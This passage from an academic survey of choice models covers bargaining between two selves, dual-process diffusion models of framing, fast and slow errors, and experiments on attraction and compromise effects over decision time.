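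The compromise effect is also hard for this model to explain. The middle camera is never first in the couple's rankings by price and by quality, so no value of q would lead anyone to buy it when all three are on sale. One self would have to rank the middle camera first, and then choosing it would no longer be a compromise between two criteria. With only two rankings, the model must also give one of the three cameras a share of zero, so no single person in it could produce the shares of 30, 45 and 25 percent in the opening example.

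### Two selves that bargain

De Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, argue that the attraction and compromise effects may both arise when a person tries to choose without a single criterion for ranking the options. They model her choice as a bargain between two selves, each with its own ranking.

Their rule is *fallback bargaining*. Each self first names its favourite. If the favourites differ, each self adds its second choice to its list, then its third, until some option is on both lists. The person takes that option. An equivalent method is to count how many options on the menu each self ranks below a given option, and to use the smaller of the two counts as that option's score. The option with the highest score wins, because an option is on both lists only once the self that likes it less has added it. The working paper *Reason-Based Choice* (2009) lists other names that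 economists have used for this solution, including unanimity compromise and Rawlsian arbitration. The rule also applies to two people bargaining over a list of options.

The rule produces attraction in the opening laptop example, where the decoy is a slightly heavier copy of B. One self ranks the laptops by lightness, and the other ranks them by screen size, with ties going to the lighter laptop.

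| Menu | Laptop | Number below it, by lightness | Number below it, by screen | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, decoy | A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| | B | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| | Decoy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With only A and B on the menu, the selves disagree and the options tie. With the decoy on the menu too, the screen self no longer ranks B last, so the person chooses B. If the person breaks ties by tossing a coin, adding the decoy raises B's share from 50 to 100 percent, which violates regularity.

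Replacing B's decoy with a heavier version of A reverses the result. The lightness self then ranks the laptops B, A, decoy, while the screen self ranks them A, decoy, B. The smaller of A's two counts is now 1, and A wins. The rule therefore passes the two-decoy test that the fixed mixture fails. Each decoy helps the laptop it resembles because it ranks below that laptop for both selves but above the competitor for one.

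The same method produces the compromise effect. One self now ranks cameras by price, cheapest first, and the other by quality.

| Menu | Camera | Number below it, by price | Number below it, by quality | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, middle | Cheap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | Cheap | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| | Expensive | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The middle camera ties with the cheap one and, by symmetry, with the expensive one, but beats both when all three are on sale. Here either extreme pushes a person toward the middle, whereas in the models of self-control only a more tempting extreme could. The rule favours whichever camera is in the middle of the menu, so with four cameras, a to d in order of price, she takes b from {a, b, c} and c from {b, c, d}.

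Bhardwaj and LiCalzi study a similar rule, but it requires the choice to be some self's favourite. When the two favourites differ, control goes to the self whose favourite the other self ranks higher. This rule produces attraction, since the screen self ranks B second while the lightness self ranks A last. It does not produce compromise, because the middle camera is neither self's favourite and so cannot be chosen. The two extremes tie, since each self ranks the other's favourite last. To produce compromise, a rule must let the person choose something that neither self likes best.

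Some of the bargaining rule's predictions are probably wrong. In a pair, a person either takes the option that both selves prefer or is equally torn between the two, so no single person could choose x over y 60 percent of the time. Choice cycles are impossible, because she takes x over y for certain only when both rankings place x higher, and no ranking can do that around a cycle. The rule also uses only the order of the options, so a decoy that weighs half a pound more than B works exactly as well as one that weighs two pounds more.

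The model also predicts that if a shop offers one decoy for each laptop, the decoys cancel out and A ties with B again. Adding a second decoy for A breaks the tie in A's favour. A decoy that is worse than both laptops on both criteria leaves the tie in place. This last prediction conflicts with the evidence Manzini and Mariotti cite that such decoys can help a target.

The compromise effect may instead come from the order of the options. According to Manzini and Mariotti, experiments by Mochon and Frederick suggest that the second of three options is more salient whatever its attributes, and that this may explain the result better than a taste for compromise. An experimenter could test this by displaying the cameras in random order. If people still moved toward the mid-priced camera, bargaining would remain a plausible explanation.

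### Why adding ranks does not reward the middle

A person could also combine the two rankings by adding them up. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) studies a rule of this kind. People rank the options separately on each attribute, such as weight or screen size, and give each attribute an amount of attention between 0 and 1. With three options, the one ranked first on an attribute gets half of the attention to that attribute, the second gets a third, and the third gets a sixth. An option's choice probability is the average of these amounts across attributes, and the person buys nothing with the remaining probability.

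Suppose a shopper's attention is 0.9 for screen size and 0.6 for weight. With only A and B on the menu, she chooses A more often, because it comes first on the attribute that gets more attention. With B's decoy on the menu, the shares are:

| Laptop | From weight | From screen | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 | 27.5% |
| B | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 | 30% |
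| Decoy | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20 | 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15 | 17.5% |

B overtakes A, so the additive rule produces attraction. But Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that the rule cannot produce a compromise effect in which the middle option beats both extremes. If one camera comes second on every attribute, it gets a third of the attention to each. On each attribute, the two extremes get a half and a sixth, which also average a third. The middle camera's share is therefore always halfway between the other two. With attention of 0.9 to price and 0.6 to quality, the shares are 27.5 percent for the cheap camera, 25 for the middle one and 22.5 for the expensive one. No attention levels could produce the opening example's 30, 45 and 25 percent.

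The counts in the bargaining tables explain the difference. With a decoy, the totals differ. B has 2 + 1 = 3 options below it across the two rankings, A has 2 and the decoy has 1, and B wins whether the rule adds the two counts or uses the smaller one. In the compromise case, the counts are 2 + 0 for the cheap camera, 1 + 1 for the middle one and 0 + 2 for the expensive one. The totals are equal, so adding the counts doesn't favour any camera, but the smaller count is 1 for the middle camera and 0 for the other two. A compromise effect therefore requires a rule that favours balance between the two rankings. A rising cost of self-control differs from a proportional one in the same way.

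A rule could also reward balance by adding one to each count and multiplying the results, instead of taking the minimum. This would give 3 for each extreme and 4 for the middle. Basu Mallik and colleagues characterise a multiplicative rule, but it gives credit only for first place on an attribute, so a camera that comes second on everything gets no more credit than one that comes last on everything. Their rule obeys regularity for a fixed set of attributes, so a decoy can raise the target's share only by changing which attributes the shopper considers.

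### How many selves an inconsistency needs

Adding selves to a model lets it explain more inconsistencies, and with enough selves it can explain any set of choices. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi cite a result of this kind by Kalai and colleagues. With ten options, for example, a person could have ten selves, each with a different favourite. Whatever she chose from each menu, we can then attribute the choice to the self whose favourite it is.

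Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that the problem is much more general. They consider rules that combine several utility functions, one for each self, into one choice, in a way that may depend on the menu. Even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine, the theory typically has no testable implications unless she also restricts the number of selves. The proof uses a linear relationship between the number of selves and the range of behaviour they can explain.

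The working paper *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012) measures how far a person's choices depart from consistency by counting "mistakes". If the rule is scale-invariant, which roughly means that the units of utility do not matter, at most five selves per mistake are needed to account for almost any behaviour.

This guarantee applies to large numbers of selves, not to two. Two selves may be unable to produce even a single mistake, depending on the mistake and on how the selves combine. But the result does not rule out complex behaviour from two selves. The two laptop selves above reverse their choice for one decoy after another, and each reversal is an inconsistency by the usual standard.

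Models with only two evaluators are therefore testable in large part because they allow only two. If the data refute a model with two bargaining selves, adding a third makes it more flexible, and with enough additions no data could refute it. The modeler needs independent evidence for the number of selves, as Ambrus and Rozen also recommend. For a couple this is easy, because there are two partners. For one person, psychology does not clearly justify stopping at two. Dual-process theory seems to supply that number, but Evans and Stanovich hold that intuition consists of many processes.

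Two criteria applied in sequence can produce choices that two selves taking turns to decide cannot. In an example by Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, a person chooses x₁ from {x₁, x₂, x₃}, x₂ when e is added to the menu, and x₃ when d is added too. A self whose ranking picks x₂ from four options must also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it, so a different self must have made the first choice. By the same argument, the third choice requires a third self. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi generate all three choices with two criteria. The person uses one to eliminate options and the other to choose among those that remain.

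## Intuition first, deliberation second: models that unfold in time

A rule that applies two criteria in sequence sets their order but not how long a person takes to choose. Even Pennesi's rule treats the decision time as given, like the length of a supermarket queue. Many psychologists instead explain a choice and its timing together, as the result of evidence that builds up.

### How evidence builds up to a choice

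Suppose a person is choosing between options A and B. Her attention shifts between their good and bad points, and each shift adds a little support for one option. She keeps a running balance of this support, which is positive when A is ahead. She chooses A as soon as the balance reaches a boundary, θ, and B as soon as it reaches −θ. The balance moves toward A at an average rate μ, called the *drift*, with random noise added. In the standard version, called the *drift-diffusion model*, the drift is constant and the balance starts at zero.

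If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the model gives

chance of A = 1/(1 + e^(−2μθ)),

average decision time = θ × tanh(μθ)/μ,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With θ = 1 and a drift of 0.5, she chooses A 73 percent of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average. If A is much better and the drift is 3, she almost always chooses A and takes only 0.33 seconds. Moving the boundaries out to 2 makes her more careful. With a drift of 0.5, she then chooses A 88 percent of the time but takes 3 seconds. In this version, she takes equally long on average whether she ends up choosing A or B.

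### Two stages of evidence

Diederich and Trueblood (2018) turn this into a dual-process model by giving each system its own drift. The intuitive system runs first. At some point the deliberate system takes over, and the balance continues from its current position. If the balance reaches a boundary before the switch, the person chooses without deliberating. Unlike Mukherjee's sum of feeling and expected value, this model predicts how long a choice takes.

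They designed the model for the *framing effect*, in which people choose differently when the same outcome appears as a gain or as a loss. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2015), in *A Dual-process Model of Framing Effects in Risky Choice*, give an example from an early version. A person receives $64 and must choose between a sure option and a gamble with a 56 percent chance of keeping it all and a 44 percent chance of keeping nothing. The sure option always leaves her with $36, but it reads "Keep $36" in the gain frame and "Lose $28" in the loss frame.

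The intuitive system values the options by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people distort amounts and probabilities. An amount x has the value x^0.88, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 56 percent chance gets a weight of only about 0.45. The gamble is worth 0.45 × 64^0.88 = 17.6 in both frames. Keeping $36 is worth 23.4. Losing $28 out of $64 is worth 38.9 − 42.2 = −3.4, which is worse than ending up with nothing. The deliberate system compares expected amounts, $35.84 for the gamble and $36 for the sure option.

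| | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive value of the gamble | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Intuitive value of the sure option | 23.4 | −3.4 |
| Intuitive drift toward the gamble | −5.9 | 20.9 |
| Deliberate drift toward the gamble | −0.16 | −0.16 |

Intuition favors the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, while deliberation leaves the decision maker almost indifferent in both.

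Turning drifts into choice shares requires a scale for the noise. As an illustration, divide the intuitive drifts by ten, set the noise variance to 1 per second and treat the deliberate drift as zero. Suppose that the switch comes at a random moment, after half a second on average. If the balance is x at the switch, only noise moves it from then on, and it ends at the gamble's boundary with probability (x + θ)/(2θ). The same expression gives 1 or 0 for choices that she has already made. The average balance is the intuitive drift μ multiplied by m, the average time that intuition runs before she switches or chooses. Therefore

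chance of the gamble = 1/2 + μm/(2θ).

| Boundary θ | Gamble, gain frame | Gamble, loss frame | Framing effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 16 |
| 2 | 43% | 71% | 28 |
| 1 | 40% | 79% | 39 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 43% | 72% | 29 |

A person under time pressure presumably sets closer boundaries, so she more often chooses before deliberation begins. This enlarges the framing effect, as Guo and colleagues found in their simulations. But the effect shrinks when the boundaries are so close that noise pushes the decision process to one of them before the drift has had much influence. Severe time pressure should therefore produce haphazard choices rather than a strong framing effect.

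The framing effect also grows with the length of the intuitive stage. With θ = 1, it is 13 points when that stage lasts 0.1 seconds on average, 39 points at 0.5 seconds and 61 points at 2 seconds.

If the two systems favour different options, the majority choice can reverse as the intuitive phase gets longer. Suppose a risk-averse person faces the loss frame. Her intuitive drift is 0.2 per step toward the gamble, and her deliberate drift is 0.1 per step toward the sure option. With boundaries at 10 and a noise variance of 1 per step, she takes the sure option 83 percent of the time if the intuitive phase lasts 5 steps on average, 64 percent if it lasts 20 and 42 percent if it lasts 50.

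The model also predicts that, when both systems favour the same option, people choose the more popular option faster if the intuitive drift is stronger and the less popular option faster if the deliberate drift is stronger. In the second case, this is because they mostly choose the less popular option early, before the evidence against it becomes strong.

### Serial or parallel

Diederich later compared this serial model with a parallel one. A simple race between the systems would make deliberation irrelevant, because the fast system would nearly always win. In her parallel model, the person therefore switches rapidly between the two drifts. The stronger drift sets the overall direction, and the framing effect hardly depends on how long the person stays in each system before switching.

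She fitted both versions to choices by 195 people, with and without a one-second limit. The serial model matched the choice shares in both frames, whereas a parallel model with equal time in each system matched them only in the gain frame. A parallel version that began with intuition and allowed unequal times did almost as well as the serial one, which is unsurprising because intuition followed by long deliberation is practically a serial process. None of the versions matched the decision times well. Diederich and Trueblood had earlier compared several dual-process versions with two single-process models on the same data, and one dual-process version did significantly better than the rest.

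### Framing under time pressure

Guo and colleagues tested the central prediction, that time pressure enlarges framing effects, with 49 students, who made 160 choices with a one-second limit and 160 without. The question was open because some earlier research had suggested that framing effects grow as people deliberate. The students made the choice that framing favours 64 percent of the time without a limit and 71 percent of the time under the limit, while their average decision time fell from 1.37 to 0.49 seconds. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* (Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, 2017) reports that time pressure again enlarged the effect in further experiments, from which Diederich's 195 participants come.

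Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, suspected a different cause. A person cannot use information she has not looked at, and looking takes time. They repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and published their plan in advance. Of 61 participants, 40 met the criteria for the eye-tracking analysis and 45 met those for the choice analysis.

| | No limit, gain | No limit, loss | One second, gain | One second, loss |
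|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble | 52% | 64% | 34% | 64% |
| Looked at the gamble first | 42% | 58% | 32% | 60% |

The limit enlarged the framing effect from 12 to 30 points, and the entire increase came from choices in the gain frame. The two-stage model with the prospect-theory values above doesn't easily explain this asymmetry, because its intuition is much stronger in the loss frame. In the illustration, moving the boundaries from 4 to 1 changes the gamble's share by 7 points in the gain frame and 16 in the loss frame. A modeler can fit the asymmetry by letting intuition last longer in one frame than the other, but would then have to explain that difference.

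Roberts and colleagues explain the results by where people look. Each option appeared as a pie chart, with one shade for money kept and another for money lost. A sure gain is a solid disc in the rewarding shade, which people can notice from the corner of the eye. Under time pressure, participants looked at it first more often. They also chose after a single look on 54 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent without a time limit, and they rarely chose an option they had not looked at. When they looked at both options under time pressure, they tended to choose the second. Roberts and colleagues think that people accept the first option if it seems good enough and otherwise move on to the other. Consistent with this, participants were less likely to look further when the first option had a high expected value, except when it was a sure loss.

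Much of the framing effect remains after accounting for which option people looked at first. The odds ratios that Roberts and colleagues report imply that, under the time limit, people in the gain frame took the gamble about 47 percent of the time when they looked at it first and 28 percent when they looked at the sure option first. In the loss frame, the figures are about 68 and 57 percent. The frame therefore shifted choices by 20 to 30 points among people who had looked at the same option first. The attention account works only if people also react differently to a sure gain and a sure loss once they have seen them, and an intuitive system could produce that reaction.

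Other parts of the evidence are also weaker than the replication. Roberts and colleagues predicted that looking at the sure option first would strengthen framing, but it did not. They proposed the tendency to choose whatever one sees first and the "good enough" rule only after seeing the data. They recorded where people looked but did not control it, so people may have looked first at an option because they already leaned toward it. Still, the account might explain why time pressure *reduced* framing effects in some experiments. Those experiments relied more on text, which people cannot take in at a glance.

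### Fast errors and slow errors

A second group of models uses decision times to tell whether two processes are at work. *A dual-process diffusion model* (Alós-Ferrer, 2018) describes a utility process and a heuristic process, each of which accumulates evidence in its own way. Chance determines which of them makes the choice, as in the fixed mixture, so neither has to run first. The heuristic process, which represents intuition, is faster and more consistently chooses the option it favours.

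Suppose the deliberate system decides 60 percent of the time, takes 3 seconds and gives the correct answer, meaning the one it favours, with probability 0.7. The intuitive system decides the other 40 percent of the time, takes 1 second and picks its own favourite with probability 0.9. When the two systems conflict, the intuitive favourite is the error.

| | Error rate | Average time, correct answers | Average time, errors |
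|---|---|---|---|
| The systems conflict | 54% | 2.8 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| The systems agree | 22% | 2.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

When the two systems conflict, two thirds of errors come from the intuitive system, so errors are fast on average. When they agree, the intuitive system rarely errs, so most errors come from the deliberate system and errors are slow. Correct answers take longer under conflict than under agreement. This prediction generalises the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the ink colour when the word "blue" is printed in red.

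Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer confirmed all three predictions in *Fast or Rational?*, using a task in which people could either update their beliefs by Bayes' rule or repeat whatever had paid off before. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2026), in *Errors, fast and slow*, reanalysed 31 experiments from several areas of psychology and found that the model successfully predicted when errors would be fast and when they would be slow. However, an experiment with slower probability judgements confirmed the two predictions about conflict but found no significant evidence that errors are slow when the systems agree.

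### Separating noise from shortcuts

Near-indifference alone makes people slower and more prone to error, which a researcher may mistake for evidence of a second system. *Noise and Bias* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani, 2025) therefore models both near-indifference and a second system as sources of error. Its rule has the same algebra as the fixed mixture, in which deliberation never errs and intuition is random. But in this rule deliberation is noisy, especially when the options are close, and the shortcut picks its favourite with a constant high probability whenever something triggers it.

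In their first experiment, on probability judgement, 166 students guessed which of two urns a computer had drawn four balls from. In one block, the left-hand urn held 7 black balls and 3 white ones, and the right-hand urn held 3 black and 7 white. If the computer picks the left-hand urn with probability 0.3 and the sample has three black balls and one white, Bayes' rule gives a 70 percent chance that the sample came from the left-hand urn. A person who takes the shortcut of ignoring the sample still guesses the right-hand urn. If each urn is equally likely at the start, the shortcut favours neither.

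Students made fewer errors when the expected payoffs were further apart, whether the shortcut conflicted with Bayes' rule, agreed with it or did not apply. For a given payoff difference, they made many more errors under conflict. Their correct answers took about twice as long under conflict as under agreement. After allowing for difficulty, errors were about 37 percent faster than correct answers under conflict and about 10 percent slower under agreement.

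The second experiment concerned the certainty effect, the preference for sure prizes that underlies the Allais paradox. People who take a sure prize over a larger one that is only likely often switch to the larger prize when the experimenter divides both chances by four. Expected utility rules out this switch. Among 128 students, it occurred in 35 percent of cases and the opposite switch in 8 percent, but noise alone could produce such an imbalance, because dividing the chances also brings the options' utilities closer together and makes errors more likely.

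Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore estimated each student's utility function from 32 separate choices and examined pairs in which the student should be almost indifferent. If α is the cognitive weight and h is the probability that the shortcut, when it determines the choice, produces the sure option, the student takes the sure option with probability α/2 + (1 − α)h. This is her rate of correct choices when the sure option is slightly better, and one minus this is her rate when it is slightly worse. The two rates differ by (1 − α)(2h − 1). The estimated difference was 55.5 percentage points, which implies that the shortcut determined at least 55 percent of these choices. In pairs with no sure option, the difference was close to zero.

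This evidence for a second process is weaker than it appears. In the model, the chance of taking the sure option is about 77 percent on either side of the point of indifference, and only the definition of a correct answer changes there. The result therefore shows that students usually took the sure option when their estimated utilities left them indifferent, which they would also do if a single system valued certainty. The other pairs rule out a general mistake in measuring students' attitudes to risk, but not a taste for certainty.

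The remaining evidence is the decision times, which again followed the predicted pattern. In the certainty experiment, however, most answers under conflict were errors, so people might simply have chosen quickly what they preferred. The urn experiment is stronger evidence because the students answered correctly more than half the time even under conflict, and their errors were still faster than their correct answers.

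### What a single system can explain

A fast choice is not necessarily an intuitive one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate this with people who divide money between themselves and someone else. Some decide quickly because they care strongly about the other person, and others decide slowly because they care less, which makes the choice close. Everyone uses the same process, but an observer might conclude that generosity is intuitive and selfishness deliberate. In the drift-diffusion example above, the same person took 0.33 seconds when the drift was 3 and 0.92 seconds when it was 0.5.

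Comparing errors with correct answers avoids this mistake, but it doesn't prove that there are two systems either. Suppose a single balance starts partway toward one option, for instance because the person knows that one urn is more likely before she sees any balls. With a drift of 1 toward the correct answer, boundaries at 1 and a starting point of 0.5 or −0.5, the standard formulas give:

| Balance starts nearer to | Error rate | Average time, correct answers | Average time, errors |
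|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer | 36% | 0.99 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| The correct answer | 3% | 0.42 seconds | 0.99 seconds |

This reproduces the whole pattern of fast and slow errors with one system and one drift. A head start also enlarges framing effects under time pressure. When the evidence favours neither option, a balance that starts at x reaches the gamble's boundary with probability 1/2 + x/(2θ), which moves further from one half as the boundaries get closer. This is the two-stage formula with x in place of μm, so in this case an intuitive stage and a head start give the same choice shares, and experimenters need more than choice data to distinguish them.

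Very easy conflicts would be one way to test a head start against a mixture. With a head start, errors disappear when the evidence is strong enough. In the mixture with the numbers used above, the intuitive system still decides 40 percent of choices, so at most 64 percent of answers under conflict can be correct. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also consider a version in which people suppress the shortcut more often when the difference in value is large, and the test might not distinguish that version from a head start.

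*Softmax* models, a form of the Luce rule with exponential weights, also describe one system that improves with time. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, give option a the weight

e^(u(a)/λ(t) + b(a))

when the person has time t to decide. Here u is the option's true value to her, b is her initial bias and λ(t) is noise. With no time at all, she chooses by bias alone. They prove that if λ falls as t grows, more time always makes her more likely to obtain at least any given value, and if λ falls to zero she ends up choosing the best option.

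Suppose she begins with a bias that makes her choose x over y 80 percent of the time, and that y is better by one unit. She chooses y 40 percent of the time when λ is 1, 65 percent when it is 0.5 and 93 percent when it is 0.25. An observer might think deliberation had overruled her intuition, but she had only learned more about the options.

The framing data count against this rival. If the frame affects only the initial bias, the ratio of the odds of gambling in the two frames should be the same at every time limit. In the experiment by Roberts and colleagues, the average shares imply that the odds were 3.5 times as high in the loss frame under the time limit, but only 1.6 times as high without it. If the loss frame also raised the gamble's true value u, the ratio should grow with time, not shrink. Softmax also satisfies IIA at each time limit, so it cannot produce the attraction and compromise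 effects whose development over time experimenters have studied.

Forst and Glöckner argue for a single system with a different mechanism. In their network model, people reinterpret the evidence as they decide instead of just adding it up. This model best described 59 percent of participants, and that share did not differ significantly between those told to decide spontaneously and those told to reflect. Another 28 percent seemed to weigh and add the experts' predictions, and 13 percent followed simpler rules. The network also predicted decision times and confidence better in the reflective group than in the spontaneous group. If reflection had made people switch to step-by-step rules, those predictions should have been worse.

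Forst and Glöckner acknowledge that wider boundaries in an accumulation model could explain why reflective participants were slower and more accurate. They prefer the network partly because the two groups were about equally confident and because people decided faster when the evidence was more consistent. But even the participants told to decide spontaneously took 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 seconds for the reflective group. Guo and colleagues' students took about half a second under time pressure. If intuition gives way to deliberation within the first second or two, as the two-stage model allows, both of Forst and Glöckner's groups had time to deliberate, so the experiment could not have detected the switch.

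## Attraction and compromise effects as people take longer to choose

Experimenters can also use context effects to look for a switch from intuition to deliberation. If intuition causes these effects and deliberation corrects them, they should be strongest in quick choices and fade as people take longer. But under deadlines, the effects grow as people get more time. When experimenters paid people to improve on their first choice, the attraction effect appeared within seconds and then mostly vanished. How far these results conflict depends partly on how reliable the effects are.

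### From consumer products to rectangles

When Huber, Payne and Puto ran their experiments on consumer products in 1982, the leading theories of choice, including Tversky's explanation of the similarity effect, implied regularity. Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote (2014), in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice*, credit these experiments with the first demonstration that a new option can raise the share of an old one. A *range* decoy is slightly worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute, and a *frequency* decoy is slightly worse on the target's stronger one. The decoy in the opening laptop example is a frequency decoy because it is heavier than B, whose stronger attribute is weight. Range decoys have produced larger attraction effects. Simonson's 1989 experiments on compromise also showed that the attraction effect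 grew when people had to justify their choices.

Later experimenters found context effects in choices among gambles, job candidates and political candidates, and in animals such as frogs and honey bees. Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote summarise an experiment in which Trueblood asked people which of three suspects had most likely committed a crime. Each suspect came with two numbers, one for the strength of each eyewitness's evidence. Trueblood tested each effect on a separate group of people.

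| Effect | Share of the target | Share of the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 53% | 40% |
| Compromise | 48% | 38% |
| Similarity | 51% | 31% |

In the similarity test, the target is the option that the decoy does not resemble. Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found all three effects (attraction, compromise and similarity) when people judged which of three rectangles was largest, with height and width as the attributes. The task did not depend on what people liked, so explanations based on the pain of giving something up, such as loss aversion, do not easily explain this result.

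Other researchers doubt that the attraction effect matters outside such experiments. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found the effect when every attribute was described by a number, but typically not when people tasted a drink or saw a hotel room's quality in a photograph. For example, one numerical description rated a toaster oven 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. For televisions, replacing a picture-quality score with pictures of varying haziness removed the effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that they had never expected an effect where people already have strong preferences. Researchers have reported decoy effects in purchases from an online diamond retailer, but little effect in choices among films and other realistic options.

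The attraction effect sometimes persists when options are shown as pictures. In three online experiments, Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* replaced tables of numbers with scatterplots, and two of the three gave good evidence of the effect. It seems to depend on whether people can easily see that the target is better than the decoy, which is obvious from two numbers but not from two slightly different photographs.

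The layout of the screen can reverse a context effect. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reviews experiments that presented the same numbers in two ways. When each option had its own row, people showed attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. When each option had its own column, they showed the similarity effect, little or no attraction, and a reversed compromise effect. In choices among three rectangles, the attraction effect appears when the rectangles are close together in a line and reverses when they form a triangle. *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (Trueblood, Murrow and colleagues, 2023) uses the attention people pay to similar options to explain why context effects vanish or reverse.

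More recent work has not resolved this inconsistency. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that context effects are common across many kinds of choice but disappear or reverse under some conditions. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes the effect as robust when people choose by value but inconsistent when they judge what they see. Some of the variation comes from differences between people. Hao and Lewis (2024) show that individuals rank the attributes differently, and that these rankings partly explain whose choices a decoy reverses.

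The effects may still be real, but this limits what we can learn from comparing quick choices in one experiment with slow choices in another. A difference in layout or in the use of numbers could easily have a larger effect than time.

### Twenty seconds to find the cheapest fuel

Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, avoided that problem by following the same people through the same choice. Participants received a budget, bought a fixed amount of petrol from one of several offers and kept the money they did not spend. Each offer gave a quantity and a price, but not the price per litre. A screen might have shown 3 litres for €3.00, 3 litres for €3.30 and 2 litres for €2.10. The second offer, the decoy, is obviously worse than the first, the target. Comparing the target with the third offer, the competitor, takes some arithmetic, which shows that the target is about 5 percent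 cheaper per litre.

After a two-second preview, participants had 20 seconds to click on an offer, and they could change their minds as often as they liked. The computer then drew one of the 20 seconds at random and paid them for the offer they had selected at that moment. If they had not clicked by then, it picked an offer at random. This gave them a reason to choose early and to correct an early choice that looked wrong.

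The competitor's price per litre was between 85 and 115 percent of the target's. People should favour a cheaper target even if decoys have no influence, so the target's lead over the competitor is a fair measure of the attraction effect only when the two prices are equal. When they differ, Gaudeul and Crosetto compare screens on which the price advantage is reversed. If people choose the target 75 percent of the time when it is 15 percent cheaper, and the competitor 65 percent of the time when the competitor is cheaper by the same margin, the attraction effect is 10 percentage points.

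The first experiment had 111 participants, about half of them students. Some saw quantities as numbers and others as partly filled petrol cans. The second experiment had 198 participants, almost none of them students, and used clearer pictures.

| | Experiment 1, numbers | Experiment 1, pictures | Experiment 2, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 | 63 | 198 |
| Average time of first click | 5.3 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
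| Average time of second click | 8.8 seconds | 9.4 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Screens with only one click | 31% | 28% | 49% |
| Attraction effect after 20 seconds | near zero | near zero | about a third of its peak |

In the first experiment, the target's lead over the competitor peaked at about 25 points and then fell almost to zero. In the second, it also rose and fell but stayed significantly above zero. The pattern appeared on the first screens, so participants did not need practice to overcome the decoy.

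#### Slow people and changed minds

The target's lead can shrink over time because later choosers favor it less or because people who chose it switch to the competitor. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose within four seconds, 42 taking the target and 18 the competitor, so the target leads by 40 percentage points among those who have chosen. If the other 40 people choose later and split evenly, the lead falls to 24 points, although nobody has changed their mind. If 12 of the people who took the target then switch to the competitor, the lead falls to zero.

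The late choosers show only that people differ. Careful people may be both slower and harder to influence, in which case giving a hasty person more time would make no difference. The 12 who switch show that the same person can choose the target at first and reject it later. To separate differences between people from changes of mind, Gaudeul and Crosetto recalculated the lead using only first clicks. In the first experiment, this lead also fell from its peak, but by less, so revisions account for most of the decline.

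#### Why equal prices matter

Most experimenters make the target and the competitor about equally attractive, because a decoy is then most likely to change the choice. But someone who is indifferent between them loses nothing by taking the target, and further thought gives her no reason to switch. In Gaudeul and Crosetto's first experiment, the attraction effect lasted only when the target and competitor had the same price per litre. It faded when one was the better offer, so participants could earn more by continuing to calculate. In the second experiment, the effect also weakened when the prices were equal, so indifference does not always preserve it.

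#### A race run twice

Gaudeul and Crosetto explain the decline with a model that Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote developed for context effects. In this model, evidence for each option builds up over time, and the person chooses the first option whose evidence reaches a threshold. How fast an option's evidence builds up depends on how the option compares with each of the others, one attribute at a time, and people give more attention to small differences than to large ones.

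Suppose a target scores 4 and 6 on two attributes, a competitor scores 6 and 4, and a decoy scores 3.4 and 6. Each difference d counts as d × e^(−0.5|d|), where the exponential term is the attention the difference attracts. The target beats the decoy by 0.6 on one attribute, which counts as 0.44. The target's gain and loss against the competitor cancel. The competitor beats the decoy by 2.6 on one attribute and loses by 2 on the other, but these large differences attract so little attention that they count as 0.71 and −0.74. The competitor therefore gains nothing from being better than the decoy overall.

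Suppose each option's speed is 1 plus twice its total from these comparisons, and its chance of winning is its speed divided by the sum of all the options' speeds.

| Option | Total from comparisons | Speed | Chance of being chosen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.44 | 1.89 | 63% |
| Competitor | −0.03 | 0.95 | 31.5% |
| Decoy | −0.42 | 0.17 | 5.5% |

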